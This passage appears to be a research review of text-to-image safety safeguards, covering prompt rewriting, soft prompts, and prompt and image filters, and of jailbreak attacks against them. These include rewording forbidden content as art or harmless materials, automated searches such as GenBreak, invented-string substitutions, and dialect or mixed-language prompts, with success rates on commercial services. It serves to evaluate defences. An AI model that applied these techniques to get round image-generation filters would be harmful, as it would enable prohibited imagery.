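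It is less clear how often VALOR rewrites harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Zhao and colleagues wrote 412 prompts about socially inappropriate scenes, of which about 153 were acceptable. For what they describe as the same set-up, they report a false positive rate of 0% in one table and 6.5%, or about 10 prompts, in another. When they rewrote every prompt, which makes the false positive rate 100% by definition, the share of safe images rose only from 96.8% to 97.3%. Checking prompts first therefore spared harmless ones from rewriting and reduced safety very little.

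Rewriting added between 0.6 and 2.5 seconds per prompt. That is a modest delay, particularly for services that already rewrite prompts to improve their pictures. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026), a technical report on an image model, describes a rewriter that both improves pictures and serves as a first line of content moderation.

### Adding words after an unsafe image

*DiSCO* (Zhang, Alfarra and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from the one behind T2I-RiskyPrompt, presents a system of the same name that keeps the user's words and adds new ones at the end. The system starts only after the generator has made a picture and an image classifier has flagged it.

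A language model then proposes additions to the prompt, one word fragment at a time. The generator makes a rough picture for each proposal, and DiSCO compares it with pictures from the same generator that people have labelled safe or unsafe. It has 25 of each and draws eight of each at every step. The score is

J = (1 − λ) × (average similarity to safe pictures) − λ × (average similarity to unsafe pictures).

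At the default λ = 0.5, both parts count equally. DiSCO keeps the four best versions at each step and stops after 12 fragments, having made 180 rough pictures. The generator then makes a proper image from the best version.

The researchers tested DiSCO on 1,439 adversarial prompts from four earlier attacks, all aimed at generating nudity. They used NudeNet to determine whether each attack succeeded. The table gives the average attack success rate over the four sets.

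| System | Without DiSCO | With DiSCO |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 67.1% | 46.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 42.7% | 28.1% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 18.9% | 9.8% |
| FLUX | 40.7% | 22.1% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 with Safe Latent Diffusion | 40.7% | 23.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 with SAFREE | 28.3% | 12.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 with RECE | 12.7% | 4.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ESD | 11.7% | 4.8% |

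DiSCO reduced the success rate in every case, and by a larger proportion on systems that already had another defence. But the tests used NudeNet both to trigger DiSCO and to score the results. A company could instead withhold every picture NudeNet flags, which would bring every rate in the table to zero by the same measure. DiSCO's advantage over withholding is that some people get a harmless picture instead of a refusal.

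DiSCO's search also contributes less than it appears to in the table. In a separate test of 340 prompts whose first image was unsafe, 73.2% still gave an unsafe image after the researchers added words without any search, compared with 63.1% with the search. Adding words without the search therefore accounted for nearly three quarters of the improvement.

The search is also slow, taking between 72 and 140 seconds per flagged prompt, depending on the generator and the hardware. On FLUX, it takes about as much work as generating 190 ordinary images. When the researchers applied DiSCO to 100 harmless captions, the CLIP score fell by 4.7% on average across the four undefended generators. In normal use, this drop would affect a harmless request only if the image classifier flagged it by mistake. The added words sometimes introduce an unrelated subject that is common in the training data, such as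 the Minions.

### Soft prompts and filters on the encoded prompt

To train a safety soft prompt for Stable Diffusion, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *PromptGuard*, collected 789 harmful prompts and generated pictures from them. They then edited each picture into a harmless version that kept the rest of the scene. During training, the generator predicts the noise in both versions, and the soft prompt changes to minimise

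(1 − λ) × (error on the harmless version) − λ × (error on the original).

PromptGuard uses separate soft prompts for sexual, violent, political and disturbing content. Training moves the generator toward the harmless picture and away from the harmful one. It also uses a further 200 harmless prompts, about subjects such as food and animals, so that the soft prompts leave ordinary pictures alone.

With PromptGuard, an average of 5.84% of images were unsafe according to one classifier and 6.18% according to LlavaGuard, a multimodal language model for checking images. The first figure was the lowest of the nine defences compared. Because the two checks gave similar results, the soft prompt is less likely to be merely exploiting a weakness in one of them. PromptGuard was among the two best methods in each of the four categories, and Yuan and colleagues report that it preserved the quality of harmless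 pictures. However, the operator has to add the soft prompt, so anyone who runs an open generator at home can leave it out.

Filters on the encoded prompt go back to *Latent Guard* (Liu, Khakzar and colleagues, 2024), which was designed to be more robust than word lists and need less computation than large language models. It compares the encoded prompt with a forbidden concept, using a small trained network to give more weight to the words relevant to that concept. In a sentence about a murder, for example, "murdered" counts for more than "man". The operator can add a concept, such as the name of a newly elected president, without retraining.

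Liu and colleagues built a test collection with 723 harmful concepts and 226,104 prompts, and kept 145 of the concepts out of training. They tested prompts that named the concept, prompts that used a synonym, and prompts in which a program had replaced the concept with adversarial text. This is a more demanding test than checking a word list against its own source. However, a language model wrote the harmful prompts and made the harmless ones by removing the concept, so both are tidier than real users' prompts. The adversarial text also favoured Latent Guard, because the program searched for wording that the text encoder would represent in the same way as the original, and the filter examines that representation.

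*Disciplined Diffusion* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer filter of this type, which compares the encoded prompt with whole groups of harmful and harmless examples. The full system then blurs the harmful part of the picture, but the researchers also tested a version that only blocks prompts. On adversarial prompts from an earlier attack, NudeNet detected 74.5% less nudity with this version than with no protection.

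That figure is hard to reconcile with the paper's finding that the filter flags 98% to 99% of the prompts from that attack, since blocking the flagged prompts should remove nearly all the nudity. The full system's result on these prompts also differs between the main comparison (99.5%) and the test of its parts (92.8%).

Differences between papers can be even larger. SafeGen changes the generator so that it obscures explicit regions. Zhao and colleagues found that it removed 30.6% of nudity on the sexual I2P prompts, whereas *Disciplined Diffusion* reports 92.7%. Both teams used NudeNet. Researchers may run a competitor's method with the wrong settings or a different version, and they have little reason to find its best settings. A claim that a new safeguard beats eight rivals is therefore weaker evidence than the safeguard's own before-and-after figures.

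### What harmless requests lose

Stronger protection usually lowers image quality more. *Disciplined Diffusion* reports that Safe Latent Diffusion, which has four strength settings, removed 12.1% of nudity on I2P prompts at its weakest setting and 82.6% at its strongest. Between those settings, its CLIP score on harmless captions fell from 24.57 to 23.03, compared with 24.56 for the unprotected generator.

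*T2I-RiskyPrompt* includes a similar comparison of nine defences that work inside the generator. MACE, which retrains the generator to forget concepts, cut the success rate for violent content from 74.2% to 1.1%, but it also lowered the CLIP score on ordinary prompts from 30.97 to 25.08. The defence most like a prompt-level intervention was a negative prompt, which lists things the generator should avoid. It lowered the CLIP score only to 29.83, but it was less effective, cutting the success rate for violent content to 24.5% and for explicit pornography only from 97.6% to 85.9%. More effective defences did not always lower the CLIP score more, since TRCE, another retraining method, cut the rate for explicit pornography to 3.2% and still scored 30.48.

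CLIP scores don't measure refusals, because a blocked prompt produces no picture to score. The false positive rate is more useful for filters, and its effect depends on how rare harmful prompts are. Suppose 1% of 10,000 prompts are harmful, and a detector misses 11.2% of the harmful prompts and wrongly flags 6.5% of the harmless ones. These error rates are the less favourable figures for VALOR. The detector would flag about 89 harmful prompts and 644 harmless ones, so about seven out of eight flagged prompts would be harmless.

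Zhao and colleagues measured those rates on borderline prompts, so a detector should make fewer mistakes on everyday requests. Still, blocking would leave the 644 people in the example with nothing, while rewriting would give them a picture that may be close to what they wanted. When VALOR rewrote every prompt in the test on inappropriate scenes, the CLIP score was 25.84, compared with 26.17 when it rewrote only the flagged ones. This is probably the best argument for rewriting over blocking, although an automatic score doesn't show whether rewriting removed the detail the user cared about.

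### Explicit, violent and deceptive content

Researchers have tested explicit images far more than any other kind of harmful image. The main experiments in *DiSCO*, all those in *Disciplined Diffusion* and the main test of VALOR concern nudity. Prompt filters also do best on explicit images, as the text classifier's results in T2I-RiskyPrompt show.

There is less evidence on violence, and the results are generally worse. *DiSCO* includes a supplementary test on I2P prompts with four defended versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4. On average, DiSCO reduced the share of harmful images from about 32% to 18% for violent prompts and from about 13% to 5% for sexual prompts. The test used the Q16 classifier, which detected only 10.5% of explicit images in T2I-RiskyPrompt, so the figures for sexual prompts are probably too low.

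Results for violence are also harder to interpret because T2I-RiskyPrompt counts any picture with blood as a violation, including medical illustrations and accident scenes. Many companies would allow some of these pictures, so a filter can improve its score by refusing legitimate requests.

These tests hardly cover deceptive images. T2I-RiskyPrompt's category for political figures includes every picture of a politician, even an official portrait. The filters' results there mostly show whether they recognise famous names, not whether the picture would mislead anyone. A realistic photograph of a flood that never happened has no category. PromptGuard has a political category, but the seven I2P categories in the *DiSCO* test include neither politics nor deception. T2I-RiskyPrompt also has no separate category for sexual images of real people, which are both explicit and deceptive.

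### Attackers who know about the safeguard

Most of the tests of rewriting and soft prompts used adversarial prompts from earlier attacks. People who wrote harmful prompts before a safeguard existed had no reason to avoid the words or ideas it looks for. A proper test would let an attacker see what the safeguard does and adjust. VALOR did well on four sets of these older prompts, removing 98% to 100% of the nudity, but the attackers who wrote them were trying to defeat something else. The adversarial prompts for PromptGuard also came from existing collections.

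*DiSCO* comes closer to a proper test. It uses a rebuilt version of an attack called APT, in which a language model adds words to a prompt to make nudity more likely, the reverse of what the DiSCO method does. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, APT raised the success rate on sexual I2P prompts from 24.5% to 38.5%, and DiSCO then reduced it to 12.9%. On Stable Diffusion 2.0, APT raised the rate from 12.3% to 26.3%, and DiSCO reduced it to 13.6%, slightly above the original rate.

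However, APT produced its prompts first and did not adapt them to DiSCO, which could then use 180 rough pictures to find a correction. An attacker who knew about DiSCO could search for prompts that stay harmful after the correction, or for prompts whose pictures the image classifier misses, so that DiSCO never starts.

Zhang and colleagues attacked the filters in *T2I-RiskyPrompt* by using five existing methods to turn the benchmark's prompts into adversarial ones for Stable Diffusion 1.4. Some methods replaced telltale words with invented strings, and others had a language model rephrase the request. One method that used invented strings often defeated the word list, which had performed well on the original prompts. That method was least effective against the text classifier, because the encoded prompt still carried the harmful meaning. Rephrasing by a language model worked better against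 that classifier. The image filters were more vulnerable than the text filters to all five methods. Combining the four filters gave better protection across the categories, but some attacks still succeeded.

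## Laboratory tests with reworded and adversarial prompts

When a filter refuses a prompt, the user can change the wording and try again. Researchers imitate this by rewording harmful prompts, by hand or with a program, and counting how many then produce a prohibited image. Success rates range from 0% to 100%, largely because researchers attack different systems and count success differently.

For *JailbreakDiffBench*, a benchmark presented at the computer vision conference ICCV in 2025, Jin, Weng and colleagues first tested prompt filters and output checks separately. They then attacked a system that used one of each.

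### Checking prompts and checking pictures

To test prompt filters, Jin and colleagues collected 10,000 harmless prompts from real users, 3,750 harmful ones and 2,000 adversarial ones from an earlier attack, MMA-Diffusion. People reviewed the harmful prompts. In I2P, the collection used in several tests of rewriting, they judged 36.3% of the prompts to be safe or irrelevant and another 35.1% to be a matter of copyright. To test output checks, the researchers used 5,439 harmful and 6,000 harmless AI images, which people had also labelled.

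| Check | What it examines | Harmful items caught | Harmless items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | Prompt | 15.6% | 1.6% |
| Text classifier | Prompt | 83.5% | 14.6% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | Prompt | 43.8% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Prompt | 84.0% | 13.8% |
| GPT-4o, given examples | Prompt | 86.7% | 28.7% |
| Q16 | Image | 41.0% | 6.4% |
| Multihead Detector | Image | 53.5% | 4.2% |
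| OpenAI's moderation service | Image | 4.0% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | Image | 86.4% | 2.9% |

GPT-4o offers the best comparison because it checked both prompts and images. It caught about the same share of harmful prompts as of harmful images, but it wrongly flagged harmless prompts at ten times the rate of harmless images. The images may have been easier to classify, though, because the researchers used harmfulness scores to choose the prompts for the harmless images, and people then screened the results.

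Among small classifiers, by contrast, the text classifier caught far more than the two image classifiers, Q16 and the Multihead Detector, but it also raised more than twice as many false alarms. It took 18 milliseconds per prompt, while the image classifiers took 145 to 197 milliseconds per image. A company that can run a large multimodal model on every picture probably gains most from checking the picture. One that relies on small classifiers catches more by checking the prompt, if it can tolerate the extra refusals.

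The word list did far worse here than in the test by Zhang and colleagues, who had built their list from the same prompts they tested it on. Surprisingly, several filters caught adversarial prompts more often than ordinary ones. The text classifier caught 98.1% of the raw MMA-Diffusion prompts but only 64.7% of the ordinary prompts about illegal activities. MMA-Diffusion often produces strings that no person would write, and it was not designed to evade this classifier.

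Checking the image alone works less well when the harm lies in how someone will use the image, because the prompt can reveal a purpose that isn't visible in it. In *FVH-Bench*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied images such as forged records, fake app screens and diagrams of dangerous procedures. They tested safety classifiers on 500 generated images that people had confirmed as harmful and 200 harmless ones of the same types. Llama Guard 4, a classifier from Meta, caught 14.6% of the harmful images when it saw only the image and 43.0% when it also saw the prompt, with no false alarms in either case. Checking the image more carefully also helps. GPT-5.4 caught 90.8% from the image alone when the researchers had it check separate conditions for each type of harm.

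Current generators do little to stop such requests. Zhu and colleagues sent 11 generators 669 requests that reviewers had confirmed specified a clear harmful objective. The generators refused 2.45% on average, and GPT-Image-2 refused the most, at 5.38%. Users who want this kind of image therefore seldom need to disguise their requests.

### Five attacks on a system with two checks

For their attack tests, Jin and colleagues reworded 400 harmful prompts with five existing methods. They sent the reworded prompts to seven openly available generators, each protected by GPT-4o-mini as the prompt filter and the Multihead Detector as the output check. GPT-4o judged the images that got through, and people then checked its judgments.

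Three of the methods work without access to the system's internals. SneakyPrompt learns by trial and error which substitutes for sensitive words get through, DACA describes a scene in separate, innocent-looking parts, and PGJ replaces forbidden things with harmless ones that look similar. MMA-Diffusion and Ring-A-Bell use a model's internals to search for text that carries a forbidden idea. The table gives averages across the seven generators, as shares of the 400 prompts. The published results don't include the number of queries each method needed.

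| Attack | Needs access to a model's inner workings | Passed both checks | Harmful according to GPT-4o | Harmful according to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SneakyPrompt | No | 7.7% | 7.7% | 7.5% |
| DACA | No | 55.7% | 6.4% | 6.1% |
| PGJ | No | 50.9% | 4.0% | 3.5% |
| MMA-Diffusion | Yes | 4.8% | 4.8% | 4.6% |
| Ring-A-Bell | Yes | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.3% |

DACA and PGJ each got more than half their prompts past the filter, but of the prompts that passed, only about one in nine of DACA's and one in fourteen of PGJ's produced a picture that people considered harmful. As in the tests by Li and colleagues, wording that prevented the filter from detecting the harmful idea often prevented the generator from depicting it too. The share of prompts that pass therefore greatly overstates how often these attacks succeed.

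Access to a model's inner workings did not help here. Jin and colleagues explain that Ring-A-Bell leaves random fragments in its prompts, and a language model spots them easily.

It is unclear whether rewording helped, because the results don't show how often the original 400 prompts succeeded. Separate tests of the two checks allow a rough estimate. GPT-4o-mini missed about 17% of unaltered prompts in the same categories, and the Multihead Detector missed about 47% of harmful images. If every missed prompt gave a harmful image and the checks made mistakes independently, about 8% of the original prompts would have succeeded (0.17 × 0.47). That is slightly above the rate for the best of the five attacks, but it is probably too high, since some of the missed prompts would have given harmless pictures.

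### Rewording by hand

Most people whose prompts are refused have no attack software and would try other words. In *Low-Effort Jailbreak Attacks Against Text-to-Image Safety Filters*, Mustafa, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works by presenting forbidden content as art, lifestyle photography, education, an object made of some harmless material, or a detail in an innocent story.

The headline success rate of "up to 74.47%" comes from Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open model. It is the highest of 15 results, one for each combination of five kinds of rewording and three image classifiers used as judges. For this figure, a prompt counted as successful if any of four images was unsafe. With one image per prompt, the same combination scored 54.95%, and the other four kinds of rewording scored between 14% and 35%. Because the model has few safeguards, these figures mainly show how often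 a reworded prompt still led to a picture that a classifier would flag.

The tests on commercial products are more relevant. Mustafa and colleagues used the public versions of Gemini, Sora, Grok and Qwen with default safety settings, and tried each kind of rewording 150 times on each system. Success rates ranged from 49.3% to 74.0%. The harmless-material method had the highest success rate on all four systems, at least 69.3% on each.

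There are several reasons to doubt these numbers, which would be alarming if they all referred to images that the companies forbid. The paper doesn't specify who or what judged the commercial results, beyond a general reference to safety checkers and "qualitative inspection". Four of the 20 rates are impossible with 150 attempts, because they don't correspond to a whole number of successes. The most successful method tends to produce things like nude statues, which a nudity classifier may flag but many companies would allow. The paper also reports no results for plainly worded requests, so nobody can tell how many of these images the safeguards would otherwise have stopped.

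Still, even a much lower rate would matter, because this kind of rewording takes so little effort that people can easily try several times.

### Automated search

A program can make far more attempts than a person and learn from each one. In *GenBreak*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to reword prompts so that they pass filters and still produce strongly harmful images. They presented the paper at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026.

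The language model was trained against open versions of Stable Diffusion fitted with two text filters and an image filter. The attacker could see every image, including those the filters had flagged, but not the inner workings of the generator or filters. For each type of harm, preparing one set of training examples took 10,000 attempts, with 20 rounds on each of 500 starting prompts. A further stage of trial-and-error training followed. Up to three image classifiers scored each image, and an attempt counted as a success if the average score was above 0.5 and it triggered no filter.

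On Stable Diffusion 2.1 with these filters, GenBreak succeeded with 60.8% of prompts for nudity, 89.7% for violence and 84.6% for hate. The best of the earlier methods reached 4.6%, 4.6% and 18.7%. Part of this lead may be due to the scoring, because the classifiers that scored the test also supplied GenBreak's training signal. A program trained this way can learn to produce pictures that the classifiers score too highly.

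Wang and colleagues then sent GenBreak's prompts to three commercial services whose filters they knew nothing about. They used 100 prompts for each type of harm and tried each one once. They did the same with CRT, an older method designed to produce harmful and varied images but not to avoid filters. Nearly all of CRT's prompts contain sensitive words, so they are the closest thing in the study to plainly worded requests.

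| Service and type of harm | GenBreak: passed | GenBreak: harmful image | CRT: passed | CRT: harmful image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leonardo.Ai, nudity | 80% | 70% | 2% | 0% |
| Leonardo.Ai, violence | 83% | 67% | 64% | 55% |
| Leonardo.Ai, hate | 96% | 65% | 61% | 38% |
| fal.ai, nudity | 42% | 30% | 55% | 22% |
| fal.ai, violence | 100% | 80% | 99% | 74% |
| fal.ai, hate | 100% | 75% | 100% | 90% |
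| Stability AI, nudity | 95% | 47% | 60% | 0% |

Leonardo.Ai's safeguards against nudity worked almost perfectly on CRT's prompts but failed on most of GenBreak's. This is good evidence that a filter can stop plainly worded prompts and still miss those worded to get past it. The rates for violence and hate were also high on fal.ai, but that service let through nearly every prompt from either method, so there was little filtering to evade. For hate, the undisguised prompts succeeded more often, presumably because disguise made the pictures milder.

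The three services ran Stability AI's own generator or versions of FLUX, so the results may not apply to the layered systems of OpenAI or Google. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2...* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tested seven language and image models, provides a partial comparison for Google. It scored Google's Nano Banana Pro and ByteDance's Seedream 4.5 on ordinary benchmarks and under attack, with higher scores meaning safer behaviour. Under attack, Nano Banana Pro's score fell from 60.0% to 54.0%, while Seedream's fell from 47.9% to 19.7%.

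The researchers' explanation is that Nano Banana Pro tends to turn unsafe prompts into safer pictures, whereas Seedream relies on refusing them outright and has few other safeguards when a prompt gets through. With only two models compared, many other differences between them could be responsible. But the explanation is consistent with the argument for softening unsafe requests rather than only blocking them.

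*Dynamic Defense Profiling Enables Cognitive Jailbreak of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) also suggests that measures inside the generator hold up better than filters. With NudeNet as the judge, its automated attack succeeded in 80.0% to 100% of cases against two text filters and two image filters. Success fell to 55.8% against Safe Latent Diffusion and 36.8% against ESD, which both work inside the generator. These percentages are multiples of 1/95, so the test probably used 95 prompts. With a different classifier as the judge, the rates for the two internal defences changed by at most about three points. The comparison between text and image filters was less stable, since the text classifier appeared to be the strongest of the four filters under NudeNet but the weakest under the other judge.

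*Bridging the Scale Gap* (Google DeepMind, 2026) describes an automated search that starts from adversarial prompts written by people, because programs alone tend to miss harms that depend on culture and context. An attacker could start the same kind of search from prompts that other users share online.

Most of the generators in these experiments were diffusion models, so the results may understate how dangerous indirect wording is now. According to *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026), multimodal language models tend to produce more unsafe images than diffusion models on several sets of unsafe prompts. One reason is that diffusion models often misinterpret abstract prompts and produce corrupted images, while the newer models interpret them correctly. In Jin and colleagues' test, many of DACA's and PGJ's prompts passed the checks but produced nothing harmful. A generator that understands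 language better might draw more of what these prompts describe, although a filter that understands language equally well should also block more of them.

### Why the success rates cannot be ranked

It is tempting to line up the headline figures and conclude that rewording by hand, at 74%, beats GenBreak, at 70%, and that both are ten times as dangerous as SneakyPrompt. The results for SneakyPrompt alone show why this would be a mistake. Four teams tested it, with these results:

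| Test | Target | What counted as a success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kharlapenko and colleagues | Open model with Safe Latent Diffusion | Replication of the original test | 100% |
| Mustafa and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | At least one of four images unsafe, averaged over three classifiers | 37.9% |
| Mustafa and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | A single image unsafe, averaged over three classifiers | 20.2% |
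| Jin and colleagues | Seven open models with a prompt filter and an output check | Harmful image confirmed by people | 6.3% to 8.3% |
| Wang and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 2.1 with three filters | A single image with a high average classifier score | 4.6% |
| Kharlapenko and colleagues | DALL·E 3 | Explicit image according to NudeNet, and separately according to people | 0% |

MMA-Diffusion's success rate varies almost as much, from 0.2% for nudity in Wang and colleagues' test to 77.8% in Mustafa and colleagues' test with four images per prompt. Much of this variation depends on the target, since an attack that works on an unprotected generator may fail against one good filter. Counting the best of several images also raises the rate. Attacks that start with harmless prompts have a harder task than those that start with explicit ones.

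Headline figures also tend to be the best results. Ye and colleagues, for example, report success rates "as high as" 92% for prompts that mix languages. An average over all targets and types of harm would usually be lower, but more useful to a company deciding how much to trust its filter.

The number of queries can also understate the effort behind an attack. GenBreak needed only one query per prompt on the commercial services, but that count leaves out thousands of practice attempts on an open model, so it doesn't show that the method takes less effort than rewording by hand. Once someone has done that work, however, anyone who obtains the prompts can use them with almost no effort.

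Test results also depend on who or what judges the images. In *Open Models, Open Risks*, Han, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested three attacks on more than 200 openly available generators and found that counts based only on automated detectors substantially overestimate the practical risk. Some flagged images no longer show what the attacker asked for, and others are too distorted to be convincing. In an audit for a CHI 2026 workshop, Niu and colleagues also found that human and machine evaluators disagree about the same images.

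Jin and colleagues' results seem to contradict this, because human review lowered the attack success rates based on GPT-4o's judgments by at most half a percentage point. But it didn't raise the rate in any of the 35 combinations of attack and generator, so people may have reviewed only the images that GPT-4o had already called harmful. If so, the test could reveal GPT-4o's false alarms but not the harmful images it missed. Jin and colleagues also counted an attack as successful only if the harmful image matched the original request, which may have removed many doubtful cases.

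Comparisons within one study are more reliable than comparisons across studies, provided that the target, the judge and the number of attempts stay the same. The most useful ones test the original and reworded prompts on the same protected system. In *Red-Teaming NSFW Image Classifiers as Text-to-Image Safeguards*, Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) report that rewriting the prompts raised the chance of an explicit image from DALL·E 3 from 0 to more than 50%. SneakyPrompt's earlier, complete failure against DALL·E 3 was therefore a poor guide to how the product would withstand a better attack.

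## Experiments with other languages and dialects

Rewording a prompt often softens the request, so when a reworded prompt gets through, it can be hard to tell whether the filter failed or the request was less harmful. Translation is a better test because it changes the language without changing the request. If a filter blocks a prompt in standard English but allows its Jamaican English translation, the filter is reacting to the wording.

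To produce an unsafe image, a prompt must pass the filter and the generator must be able to interpret it. Most experiments on language measure only one of these two steps, and the danger appears quite different depending on which one they measure.

### The same prompts in five English dialects

In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) took 2,216 risky prompts from Zhang and colleagues' T2I-RiskyPrompt collection and 2,400 harmless captions from COCO. They used the language model GPT-5.4 to rewrite each one in African American, Chicano, Singaporean, Indian and Jamaican English, which produced 23,080 dialect prompts.

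The researchers ran the prompts through three text filters: NSFW-T, a small open classifier; Latent Guard, which checks the encoded prompt; and OpenAI's moderation service. The table's first row gives the share of Standard American English prompts that each filter flagged. The other rows give the change from that share in percentage points.

| Variety | NSFW-T: risky | NSFW-T: harmless | Latent Guard: risky | Latent Guard: harmless | OpenAI: risky | OpenAI: harmless |
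|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 71.6% | 15.6% | 37.3% | 3.8% | 30.0% | 0.2% |
| African American | +16.5 | +16.8 | +15.1 | +4.3 | −3.1 | −0.1 |
| Chicano | +4.5 | +28.2 | +7.9 | −1.0 | −1.9 | 0.0 |
| Singaporean | +2.4 | +5.7 | +4.7 | +4.8 | −1.5 | 0.0 |
| Indian | −2.2 | +0.1 | −2.7 | −2.5 | −0.2 | 0.0 |
| Jamaican | +1.6 | −7.5 | +4.4 | +2.7 | −4.6 | 0.0 |

NSFW-T scored prompts in African American English as more suspicious, whatever they described. It caught more of the risky prompts but also wrongly flagged about twice as many harmless ones. For Chicano English, its false positive rate rose by 28 points to 43.8%, but it caught few additional risky prompts. Latent Guard also flagged more risky prompts in four of the five dialects. Risky prompts in dialect were generally less likely to get past these two filters. Only OpenAI's service consistently let more of them through,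 and the increase was slight.

These changes are small compared with what the filters miss in standard English. OpenAI's service missed 1,551 of the 2,216 risky prompts in standard English and about 102 more in Jamaican English. Some of those misses occur because T2I-RiskyPrompt counts logos and politicians as risky, which a general moderation service has little reason to flag. But Latent Guard also missed most of the standard English prompts (63%).

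Kim and colleagues also tested OpenAI's service in two other languages. It caught 31.9% of risky prompts in German and 27.7% in Arabic, close to the English figure. It again caught fewer in regional varieties, with 24.1% in Bavarian and 25.2% in Egyptian Arabic. The 7.7-point drop from German to Bavarian is larger than the drop for any English dialect.

A language model wrote the dialect versions, so some might have changed in meaning. To check, the researchers had another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, translate the English dialect prompts back, then compared the results with the originals. OpenAI's service classified both texts the same way in 98.9% of cases, and a model trained to compare meanings rated 98.5% as having the same content. The dialect versions therefore seem to have preserved the meaning of the requests. However, no native speakers reviewed the prompts, so people may not write like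 this.

### Dialect or unusual spelling

Filters might do badly on dialect simply because they handle any unusual text badly. Kim and colleagues tested this with typos. For each dialect prompt, a program changed, deleted or swapped letters in the standard version until, as measured by CLIP, it was as far from the original as the dialect version was. They repeated this with five sets of random typos.

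Chicano English raised NSFW-T's false positive rate by 28.2 points, and typos explain none of that increase. Adding typos matched to the dialect lowered the rate by 0.1 points. The classifier has apparently learned to associate features of the dialect with harm.

The result for OpenAI's service is less clear. Typos alone account for 2.8 of the 4.6 points lost for Jamaican English and 1.2 of the 3.1 points lost for African American English, so about two points in each case seem specific to dialect. The paper concludes that filters react to dialect rather than to unusual text in general. That is convincing for NSFW-T, but random misspelling would cause most of the loss for OpenAI's service with Jamaican English. The comparison also relies on CLIP to measure how different two texts are, and a filter built on another model may respond to other differences.

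### Unequal blocking of dialect speakers

The extra false positives affect people who want ordinary pictures. One of Kim and colleagues' example prompts describes a boy doing a jump on a skateboard. NSFW-T, which flags any prompt that scores above 0.5, scored it 0.05 in standard English and 0.92 in African American English. Out of 1,000 harmless prompts, the filter would block about 156 in standard English and 438 in Chicano English.

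Researchers had already found this bias in text moderation. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, cite work in which tweets in African American English were up to twice as likely as others to be labelled "offensive". They argue that moderation systems both block harmless speech and miss harmful speech because they classify messages by vocabulary and surface form instead of by what the messages do. If so, changing the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other.

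Safety soft prompts have a similar problem that is harder to notice because the user still gets a picture. Kim and colleagues generated images with Stable Diffusion 1.4, with and without PromptGuard, from the same starting noise. They counted a harmless picture as over-censored if PromptGuard lowered its CLIP similarity to the standard English prompt by more than 0.1. This is a large drop, since ordinary pictures score only about 0.25.

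By this count, PromptGuard over-censored 20% of the pictures from standard prompts and 40% to 50% of those from dialect prompts. Even the 20% is surprising, because its developers, Yuan and colleagues, reported that PromptGuard preserves the quality of harmless pictures. But the measure can't distinguish a censored picture from one that is damaged or has a different layout.

Safe Latent Diffusion, which steers the noise removal instead of adding to the encoded prompt, over-censored fewer than 1% of pictures in every variety of English. But it was much less effective than PromptGuard at preventing harmful pictures. Among dialect prompts that gave harmful pictures without protection, one image classifier still flagged 54% to 66% of the pictures made with Safe Latent Diffusion, compared with 5% to 15% of those made with PromptGuard.

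The bias seems easy to remove from a text classifier. Kim and colleagues retrained the model behind NSFW-T on their own prompts, keeping the training set the same size and averaging over ten runs. When trained only on standard English, the model had an average accuracy of 95.0%, but 68.2% for the worst-served group. Its false positive rates for the dialects differed from the standard English rate by an average of 11.5 points. Training on equal amounts of all six varieties removed the difference completely.

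Training on far fewer dialect prompts worked nearly as well. When they made up 1% of the training set, about 40 prompts, the difference was about 0.1 points. At 0.5%, the difference was 5.2 points, and the researchers reduced it to 3.0 by drawing equally from every group in each round of training. A more elaborate method that also prioritizes the worst-served group reduced it only slightly further, to 2.9.

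The near-perfect results are partly due to the test's design. All the risky prompts came from one benchmark and all the harmless ones from photo captions, so a classifier could do well by learning to tell the two collections apart. GPT-5.4 also wrote the dialect in both the training and the test prompts. Prompts written by dialect speakers would vary more, so 40 examples might not be enough.

### Mixed languages in Ghana, Nigeria and India

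Many people combine languages within a sentence, for example English with Hausa or Hindi. Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues (2026), in *Going PLACES*, collected prompts from more than 500 university students in Ghana, Nigeria and two Indian states. The students used the same kind of interface as the Adversarial Nibbler competition to look for innocent-sounding prompts that produced harmful pictures. They submitted 26,139 prompt-image pairs, and about a fifth of the prompts switched languages mid-sentence.

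To test whether mixing languages helps prompts get past filters, the researchers translated the non-English parts of mixed-language prompts into English. They then ran both versions through ShieldGemma and Perspective, a Google service that scores text for toxicity, and compared the results.

| Verdict | ShieldGemma | Perspective |
|---|---|---|
| Passed in both versions | 92.97% | 74.10% |
| Flagged in English, passed when mixed | 2.13% | 5.27% |
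| Passed in English, flagged when mixed | 1.57% | 4.97% |
| Flagged in both versions | 3.33% | 15.66% |

Rastogi and colleagues emphasise the prompts that were flagged in English but passed in mixed form. ShieldGemma flagged 5.46% of the prompts in English, and 39% of those passed when mixed. Someone whose English prompt has just failed therefore has a real chance of getting a mixed version through.

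But nearly as many prompts passed in English and were flagged when languages were mixed. In one example, a filter flagged a request for a man holding *igiya*, the Hausa word for rope, but passed the same request in English. Mixing languages lowered the share of prompts that ShieldGemma flagged only from 5.46% to 4.90%, and 32% of the prompts it flagged in mixed form passed in English. ShieldGemma's decisions on borderline prompts seem to be unstable, so any change of wording gives the user another chance to pass, which may explain much of the advantage of mixing languages.

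The test covers only text filtering. The researchers also checked the submitted images with ShieldGemma 2, an image classifier, which passed 55.5% of them. That is a poor result for images that people had reported as harmful, but ShieldGemma 2 still flagged a far larger share than the text filter did. The comparison puts the text filter at a slight disadvantage, since the students had been trying to write prompts that sounded harmless.

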